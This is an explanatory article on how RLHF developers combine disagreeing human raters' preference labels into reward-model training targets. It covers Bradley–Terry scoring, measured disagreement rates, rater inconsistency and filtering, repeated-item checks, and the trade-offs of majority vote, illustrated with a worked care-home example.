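# Pooling the judgments of disagreeing human raters when training reward models

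## Preference labels, reward models and raters who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A company first trains the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, then trains it on good answers that people have written. It then asks people to compare answers the model has produced, which is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone, politeness and harmlessness seldom have one correct answer that somebody could write in advance, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

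People who compare answers largely agree on many tasks, but they often disagree on questions of morals, politics or manners. Someone then has to decide how to turn their conflicting judgments into one training signal. This decision gets little attention. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that developers of preference benchmarks normally describe only in an appendix whom they hired, how many people judged each item and how they combined the judgments into a label.

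### From a prompt to a trained model

A user sends the model a text called a prompt, such as a question about whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home. The model generates two or more answers. A rater, someone the company pays or recruits to judge answers, reads them side by side and records which of two is better. This record is called a preference label, and it sometimes includes how strong the preference is or marks a tie. If the rater ranks three or more answers, developers usually break the ranking into pairs.

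Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues) describes the usual forms of preference label. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Before training, developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The label is also purely relative, so the preferred answer may still be poor.

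Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the labels to score answers. They typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The labels cover a tiny sample of what the reward model will have to score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the model has to generalize from the answers that raters saw to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the raters to a much wider population of users.

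The last step is to further train the language model, which is now called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. Raters take no part in this stage, so their disagreement can affect the policy only to the extent that the reward model has preserved it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, but Halpern and colleagues find that these methods also have a built-in rule for combining raters.

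Human labels still go into the newest systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. AI systems now produce many such labels too, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between the two in the latest models. The question of whose judgment counts remains when an AI does the labeling. Jha had three open-weight models judge pairs that both crowd workers and screened experts had already judged. All three models matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and Jha does not know why.

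### The Bradley–Terry formula

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is 1 point higher, 0.88 if it is 2 points higher, and 0.95 if it is 3 points higher. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves them unchanged. Liu and colleagues observe that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score. A reward of 4 is meaningful only in relation to the rewards of other answers.

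Training works backwards from the labels to scores under which those labels would have been likely. Each label contributes a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)))

The loss on a label is close to zero when the reward model scores the rater's choice well above the other answer, and it grows as that choice falls further behind. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, 0.69 when the two are level, and 2.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over the dataset. When two raters label the same pair in opposite ways, any change in the scores that lowers the loss on one label raises it on the other.

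The formula has no term for who the rater is. All raters share one rA, and the model treats any departure from it as chance. Suppose seven raters prefer A and three prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of the ten had the same 70% chance of choosing A, so if they were asked again next week, the dissenters would mostly be different people. But the same tally would come from seven people who firmly prefer A and three who firmly prefer B, and then the same three would dissent every time. A single round of labels on that pair cannot distinguish the two situations. Halpern and colleagues say the usual approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. They argue that if raters really do want different things, fitting a reward model is no longer only statistical estimation, because it also aggregates preferences, much as an election does.

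The noise account is partly right. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how a model should use what it remembers about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The sample is small and the subject narrow, but part of any disagreement between raters probably comes from individual raters being inconsistent with themselves.

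### How common disagreement is

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two widely used datasets whose makers had published only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had recorded only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

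Hiring experts does not eliminate the disagreement. Two of the four raters on each MultiPref pair were screened experts, and Jha found that they disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. These reversals cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank six language models, and both groups produced the same ranking. But a reward model learns from the labels pair by pair, so Jha conjectures that the reversals might not cancel out in training. Jha did not train a reward model to test this.

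Most of those prompts were everyday requests. Raters can disagree more on moral questions. In a small exercise in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three raters judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on the preferable action roughly two times in three, for a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they judged what would benefit the person in the dilemma, their kappa was 0.92. They understood the situations in much the same way but differed about what was right, so careless reading doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The study then settled the differences by majority vote.

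Disagreement rates depend heavily on what counts as disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report disagreement in 85.3% of cases among 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany, but they counted even a 4 from one rater and a 5 from another as disagreement.

A judgment is contested when informed, attentive people disagree about it because they have different values or read the question differently. A disagreement that arises because one rater made a slip or missed an error does not make a judgment contested, although it looks the same in a table of labels.

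A minority view is a judgment that some raters, fewer than half, hold consistently, whether or not they share a demographic group. Consistency matters because, as with the repeated comparisons above, a rater who would have chosen the other answer three days later has no stable view to lose. The raters need not share a demographic group because such groups are a poor guide to who agrees with whom. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters, and no group scored above 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers written to express opposed values and a balanced one. In every country, the average lay near the balanced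 answer, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each of the opposed positions.

### Why one model needs a pooling rule

A pooling rule is the procedure that turns several raters' labels into one training target. A few approaches appear to let developers avoid choosing a pooling rule.

Developers can drop the pairs on which raters disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per pair and excluded any pair on which even the three closest raters were more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was probably too subjective or that raters had missed something. But users will still ask contested questions, and the reward model will score the answers by extrapolating from pairs on which raters agreed. Excluding contested pairs is therefore itself a pooling rule, one that gives no weight to anyone's label on those pairs.

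Developers can also collect one label per prompt, as many datasets do, so no prompt has conflicting labels. But raters with different values will still label similar prompts, and one reward model has to fit all their labels, so training pools their judgments by a rule that nobody chose.

Personalisation would reduce the need for pooling by giving each user a model that fitted them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey in which about 1,000 people ranked four answers per prompt, says that no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone, and gives this as a reason for the company's work on personalisation. It also says that a model's defaults are powerful, and the survey was meant to inform them. A new user gets the default because the system knows nothing about them, and somebody must still set the limits of personalisation. A separate model for each demographic group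 would help less than one might expect, because people within a group disagree so much.

Always giving a balanced answer does not avoid taking a side, because raters also disagree about whether answers should be balanced. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for good answers to value-laden prompts. Participants split over whether the model should take a stance or stay balanced, a disagreement the researchers describe as sometimes irreconcilable. The researchers conclude that when preferences divide like this, any single score encodes a particular compromise.

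Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that pooling judgments is still useful when a system must in the end do one thing. They object that people confuse finding a broadly acceptable answer with representing the range of preferences and how many people hold each one. A pooling rule can find a broadly acceptable answer and still completely fail to represent that range.

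### Ten raters and three answers

A small invented example lets us compare rules on the same numbers. The prompt is the question about moving a parent into a care home, and the policy has produced three answers. Answer A gives a frank verdict, answer B declines to judge, and answer C sets out the considerations on both sides. Ten raters score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and they fall into two camps.

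| Raters | A: frank verdict | B: declines to judge | C: both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Four raters | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each rater's scores yield three preference labels, one for every pair of answers, so there are thirty labels in all:

| Pair | Raters preferring the first | Raters preferring the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 6 | 4 |
| A against B | 6 | 4 |
| C against B | 10 | 0 |

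## Finding out whether a split is error, ambiguity or a difference of values

The ten raters in the care-home example split six to four between answer A, the frank verdict, and answer B, which declines to judge. How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the split. Some raters may have skimmed answer A and missed its main point. Such slips tend to fall on both sides, so labels from more raters will average them out. Or the instructions may have asked for the "better" answer, which some raters took to mean the more useful one and others the more tactful one. Additional raters will divide over the same word, so the developer needs to rewrite the instructions. Or the raters may have understood the task in the same way, but six want a frank verdict from a chatbot and four think it shouldn't give one. The reward model ought to represent this difference of values.

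A six-to-four split among raters can come from error, ambiguity or a difference of values, so a developer needs evidence beyond the tally before choosing a pooling rule. Averaging the ratings loses the minority view when raters differ in values. If the developer instead mistakes rater errors for a minority view and preserves them, the reward model is trained to reproduce those errors.

### What raters disagree about

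In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
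| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length are the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Raters also disagree when a prompt is underspecified and has two valid readings. When two models were told to pretend to be a database server, one described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Raters disagreed about how a model should refuse only in MultiPref. That dataset includes prompts from a collection about harmlessness, so how often each cause appears probably depends a good deal on which prompts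 the developers chose.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The table supports this, since errors play a part in at most a quarter of the diverging pairs. But it does not show which pairs a developer should average, rewrite or represent. Raters may split over length because their tastes differ or because nobody told them who the reader was. Even careful raters can disagree over an answer with a factual mistake, because some think the mistake matters more than others do.

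The coding is also uncertain. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is moderate. With partial credit for overlapping sets, agreement on a similar scale was 0.68 and 0.62. Because they coded pairs of answers rather than raters, a developer cannot tell from a pair marked "verbosity" whether the dissenting rater always likes short answers or happened to like this one. The distributional reward models that the team later trained learn only from the raters' labels, not from these causes.

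### Raters who have no settled view

A rater may also have no view to report. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question a few months apart. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

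Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording can produce a different preference, and the remedy is to ask more carefully. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or raters attaching different meanings to "helpful", and the developer should fix the task or screen the raters. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes and stays much the same over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that only genuine preferences should go into training unchanged, and that methods for representing diverse preferences apply only to this type.

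To see how often raters contradict themselves, researchers searched two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of answers that the same rater had scored for nearly identical prompts, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the same reply to "Hello", a plain offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

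The count of 136 overstates the problem, because a rater who gives different scores to different answers is not being inconsistent. The two answers were identical in only 65 of those pairs, and only 44 of those 65 also came from the same model. A much larger count in the appendix has the same weakness. Scores differ by 15 points or more in 55% of its 43,933 PRISM pairs, and this rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. Different answers to the same prompt would produce that pattern, but unstable opinions would not obviously do so.

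The researchers then classified the 44 strictest cases by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Another rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question, and had probably not read it the first time.

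The researchers classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This result is partly circular, because they used the type of content as evidence when classifying each case. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, so the results are more informative about small talk than about contested judgments. They also can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the researchers looked only at raters who had contradicted themselves.

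The other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 raters to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Each rater scored each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts in place of repeated ratings. This gave them 673 pairs of scores, of which 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points.

But for four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. One pair, for example, consisted of a question about how a school records grades and a broader question about the personal details it holds on pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps came from raters who had scored the more harmful prompt well above the other, as they should have. A stricter count leaves 78 of 673 (12%). In 47 of these, the rater scored two prompts more than 30 points apart when the researchers considered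 them equivalent. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

The most extreme rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Inattention is probably a poor explanation, because Li and colleagues had excluded raters who failed attention checks, and the rest gave sensible scores to plainly harmless questions. But a single researcher had judged the two requests equivalent, and raters on average scored the first 15 points higher than the second, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

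### Whether filtering removes noise or a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changes the average scores, which would stay about the same if those raters only added noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers infer that a developer who counts all raters equally gives unstable, permissive judgments as much weight as steady ones.

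That inference depends on how Li and colleagues measured inconsistency. For this analysis, they compared how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with a baseline for that rater. They didn't use repeated or reworded prompts, and they had chosen the prompts to range from benign to harmful. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about privacy, while another gives 20 to a question about how schools protect their records and 90 to a request for a named pupil's file. The second rater's scores vary more and average lower because that rater distinguishes between the two prompts. Such a rater can come out as inconsistent and permissive on this measure, and the filter would then discard the judgments a safety team needs.

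Some evidence suggests that permissiveness is partly a viewpoint. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and that more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These traits and a few psychological measures explained only 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when interactions between them were included. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter does not simply remove one demographic group. It may still remove a viewpoint, because people from different backgrounds can share one.

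In the researchers' statistical model, the theme of the prompt accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in raters' inconsistency as the identity of the rater did. A developer who drops a rater for inconsistent scores on economic harms therefore also loses that rater's consistent scores on other subjects.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure does not match the counts in their appendix, where they simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two counts (28 prompts, or 18.7%), though only the first count measures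 the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. A change on one prompt in nine would still matter for safety labels. But small panels' majorities can easily change by chance, so a fair test would compare this filtering with removing half the raters at random.

Consistency is also weak evidence that a view is genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient" for a valid measurement. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or who always picks the longer answer, will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from the other raters.

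It is doubtful that raters must be consistent for their judgments to reflect real values. The researchers' own category of genuine but unsettled preferences allows for people who have real values and still waver. Someone with an ageing parent may see the appeal of both a frank verdict and a refusal to judge, and lean one way on Monday and the other on Friday. A strict consistency filter would remove this person and keep the most certain raters, although ambivalence is likely to be common on contested questions. Repeat tests are better suited to the narrower purpose of checking for a stable minority view that pooling could lose.

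One objection the researchers discuss is that noise models could perhaps be extended to cover systematic faults in the labels, an approach they welcome. Another is that models trained with RLHF work well in practice. This may mean that the faults do little harm in ordinary use, or that people evaluate the models with equally faulty judgments, and the researchers don't know which. They also say that nobody has yet established whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

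### Asking the same raters again

Having the same raters judge the same pair again can show whether they disagree by chance or because their preferences are firm, which a single round of labels cannot show. If each of the ten raters has a 60% chance of preferring A to B each time, the chance that a given rater makes the same choice twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so about five of the ten would repeat their choice. If six raters firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B, all ten would repeat their choice.

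In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who were asked to judge the same comparison again repeated their original choice 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but the team kept only the strong preferences for training its model. Developers who discard the strength of each preference before training can't filter their data this way.

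Raters can also be self-consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original, though that is a generous margin. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the raters had different but stable ideas of what counts as similar.

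Because repetition does not reveal what those ideas are, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters for their reasons in *VariErr NLI*. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four raters decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense.

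The raters upheld 89% of their own reasons, but on 38% of the items at least one rater rejected a reason they had written. Removing the labels that raters no longer supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, but the average item still had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. The disagreements therefore contained both errors and real variation. Some raters may have changed their minds after reading other people's reasons, rather than noticed a mistake of their own.

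Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels that most of the other raters accepted, and agreement rose to 0.69. This would be a poor test for preference labels because it discards views for being unpopular, whereas self-review lets a rater keep a label that nobody else accepts.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these labels with a model that separates the sources of variation. In their notation, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

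(μj + δij), βj, ρi and σijt

Here μj is the reading of item j that people share, and δij is how far rater i's stable reading departs from it. βj is the item's ambiguity, ρi is the rater's general tendency, such as strictness, and σijt stands for passing influences such as tiredness. A single label mixes all of these, so a developer needs many raters per item to estimate ambiguity, many items per rater to estimate tendencies, and repeated labels to separate a rater's stable reading from passing influences.

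In the reanalysis, whether errors varied more between items or between raters depended on how error was defined. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they defined it as a label that the rater later rejected, nearly all the variation was between raters (1.19, against 0.05 for items). The odds that a rater would depart from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that raters would reject their own labels were about a third lower. Raters often disagreed on ambiguous items and then stood by their labels. The researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the labels, which may inflate the ninefold figure, and there were only four raters.

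They also propose a test of whether a task has one shared answer. Raters judge each other's labels, and the analyst looks at what their approval depends on. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are simply hard, and pooling towards a consensus makes sense. If it depends on who is judging whom, with some pairs of raters regularly approving each other's labels, the raters probably have different standards. A task can show both patterns at once.

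### What to collect before pooling

Much of this evidence cannot be recovered later, so developers need to plan for it before they collect labels. The table lists what to collect.

| What to collect | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rater identifier on every label | Whether the same people keep dissenting | Why they dissent |
| Several raters per item | Which items divide people | Whether the dissenters would dissent again |
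| Repeated items | Slips, passing moods and the lack of a view | A misreading that the rater repeats |
| Reworded items | Judgments that depend on surface wording | A real difference in meaning between the two versions |
| The same answers in reverse order | A habit of picking whichever comes first | Other shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer |
| Separate "tie" and "no view" options | Raters who have nothing to report | Raters who guess anyway |
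| Written reasons, which the rater later reviews | Slips and different readings of the question | Reasons invented after the choice |

"Tie" and "no view" should be separate options, because a tie means the rater judged two answers equally good, while "no view" means the rater couldn't judge them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise developers not to penalise raters for using it. If many raters choose it, the item or the instructions may be unclear.

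For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. For important datasets, they also suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of the items. Finding out whether raters interpret a word like "helpful" differently takes more work, such as comparing how groups of raters respond to the same items, or interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments.

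They consider 15 to 20 repeated items per rater enough to estimate that person's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic for choices between two answers. If a rater matches their earlier choice on 68% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the rater could be guessing or very steady. It is safer to combine the repeats across raters and find out which kinds of question get unstable answers. Whether to weight raters by their self-consistency is a separate decision.

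Written reasons take more time to collect. The raters in *VariErr NLI* each spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and another 15 hours reviewing the reasons. A developer could ask for reasons only on a sample of the items raters disagree on. Results from judging whether one sentence follows from another may not carry over unchanged to questions of value.

In the care-home example, suppose that all ten raters repeat their original scores two weeks later, and that neither rewording the prompt nor reversing the order of the answers changes their choices. The six who prefer A write that a direct question deserves a direct answer, and the four who prefer B to A write that a chatbot should not pass judgment on a family. The developer then has good evidence that the two groups read the task in the same way and have a stable disagreement about what a chatbot ought to do. More labels will not settle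 that disagreement, so the developer has to decide how much weight the pooling rule will give the four.

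## Pooling by majority vote

Majority vote combines several raters' labels on a pair of answers into one label, which names the answer that more raters preferred. The reward model then trains on this label as though one rater had given it, so the margin of the vote does not affect training. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists majority voting as a standard way to produce hard labels, which name a single winner. Zhang and colleagues also call it standard practice for reward models.

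In the care-home example, majority vote reduces thirty preference labels to three:

| Pair | Votes | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| A (frank verdict) against C (both sides) | 6 to 4 | A is better |
| A against B (declines to judge) | 6 to 4 | A is better |
| C against B | 10 to 0 | C is better |

Answer A ranks first, C second and B last. The 6 to 4 split is lost because the reward model gets the same kind of label for a narrow win as for a unanimous one. Without labels from the four dissenters to limit A's score, training can push it far above C's.

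The vote also ignores how strongly raters feel. The six who prefer A to C rate A one point higher, while the other four rate it three points lower.

### Small panels, ties and filters

Few datasets have ten raters per pair, and with a smaller panel the label depends on which raters are chosen. If a developer picks three of the ten care-home raters at random, the majority will prefer C to A one time in three. An odd number of raters prevents an even split between two answers unless raters can also record a tie, since three raters may then choose A, B and "tie".

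A panel with an even number of raters needs a rule for drawn votes, and the choice of rule can affect the results more than the choice of raters does. Jha tried several rules on all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, each rated by two experts and two crowd workers. When Jha recorded every drawn vote as a tie, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When the rule settled draws by favouring answer A over B and either answer over a tie, they chose opposite winners on 29.8%. Jha's ranking of six language models stayed the same under that rule, but another rule changed the positions of four of them.

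Developers can avoid tie rules by keeping only unanimous pairs, but this can discard most of the data. The two experts agreed with each other, and so did the two crowd workers, on only 27.6% of the MultiPref pairs. In the care-home example, only the comparison of C with B would remain, so the ten people's ratings would give the reward model no training data about answer A.

A less drastic option is to filter out disagreement before combining the labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA did this for a public dataset. At least three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the answer, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points, the team dropped the prompt, which removed about 10% of the samples. The data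 vendor also removed the labels of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Together, these filters excluded about half of the labels collected.

This procedure can make a divided panel look unanimous. Six of the ten care-home raters score answer A 5 and the other four score it 1, so any panel of five includes at least three identical scores. The procedure keeps three of these, so the published label would show no disagreement. If the developer draws the panel at random from the ten, the three scores are all 5s 74% of the time and all 1s the rest of the time.

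NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applies a similar filter to direct comparisons, which raters score from −3 to 3 with no zero. The team averages the three closest labels, rounds the result to a whole number, and excludes pairs that round to zero when it trains reward models. On polarised pairs, this average works like a majority vote. If three of five raters give 2 and the other two give −2, the filter keeps the three 2s, and the pair enters training as a clear win. Yet a milder disagreement can exclude a pair. If three raters give 1, 1 and −1, the average rounds to zero.

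Wang and colleagues wanted higher agreement because noisy labels can hinder reward model training. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 as they clarified the guidelines and removed labels, and to 0.79 after the final filter. The clearer guidelines probably improved the labels. But removing dissenting labels raises the agreement score whether or not those labels were wrong, and the literature review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises agreement scores for this reason. Wang and colleagues say that some differences come from subjectivity or individual preference, and they describe their two-point limit as a compromise.

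The filtered data produced good reward models by the usual tests. The best model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92% on RewardBench, the highest result in June 2024. But every item in that benchmark has one designated winner, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles contested judgments.

### The case for majority vote

Majority vote is simple to run, and anyone with the raw labels can check the result by recounting the votes, whereas few people could audit a fitted model of each rater's reliability. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pools the labels of eleven language models, uses majority vote because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data or tuning. The paper cites earlier comparisons in which majority vote beat more complex statistical models when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item.

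Majority vote also gives every rater an equal say. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, it is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never hurts an option when a voter switches to it. The proof does not extend to three or more answers. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can fit all three labels.

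Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether a single majority label is appropriate depends on the raters' role. If raters are applying the company's own standards to cases its staff have no time to judge, a dissenting label is usually a mistake, and a vote removes it. A majority label is also defensible if raters are giving evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct. But if they are giving evidence about what a community finds offensive, the developer should keep the percentage of raters who chose each label, because the spread of opinion is what is being measured. Finally, raters may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle their disagreements, but says the choice needs further moral argument.

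### One calculation with two readings

For questions of fact, the classic argument for majority vote is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same chance of choosing it, and that voters make mistakes independently. If that chance is above one half, adding voters in pairs makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

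Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.7. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So three raters get the label right 78.4% of the time, and the same sum for five raters gives 83.7%.

Now suppose that neither answer is correct, and that 30% of the people the developer hires from hold a minority view about which is better. The arithmetic does not change, but its meaning does:

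| Raters per pair | If 70% of judgments are right: labels that are right | If 30% of raters hold a minority view: labels that view wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |

With one rater per pair, the minority view gets its true share of the labels. Taking the majority vote of five raters roughly halves that share. Larger panels correct more errors on factual questions, but they also shrink the minority's share further on contested ones. Vote counts look the same whether raters made errors or really disagree, so a developer needs repeated items or written reasons to distinguish the two.

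Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Independence is also doubtful, since raters who read the same fluent but false answer may all be misled by it. If 60% of raters are misled, a majority of three will prefer the false answer 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time, so adding raters makes the label more likely to be wrong. In an earlier paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with weaker ones and proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. That is still a good reason to use several raters on factual questions.

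### Whose judgments the majority overrides

Researchers studied this problem in offensive language and emotion before they studied it in chatbots. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well each rater's labels matched the majority's on eight tasks. When raters judged whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 raters also agreed very little with the majority. Some of them may have been careless, but the majority label did not represent all raters equally well.

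The differences between demographic groups were much smaller. On the sentiment task, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters 0.37, while individuals within each group typically varied by about 0.26 around their group's average. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference by gender or politics. They report the racial difference as significant, but their test appears to use about 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters in the dataset, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. *The Consensus Trap* calls majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The figures are better evidence that majority vote overrides individual raters, many of whom share no obvious group.

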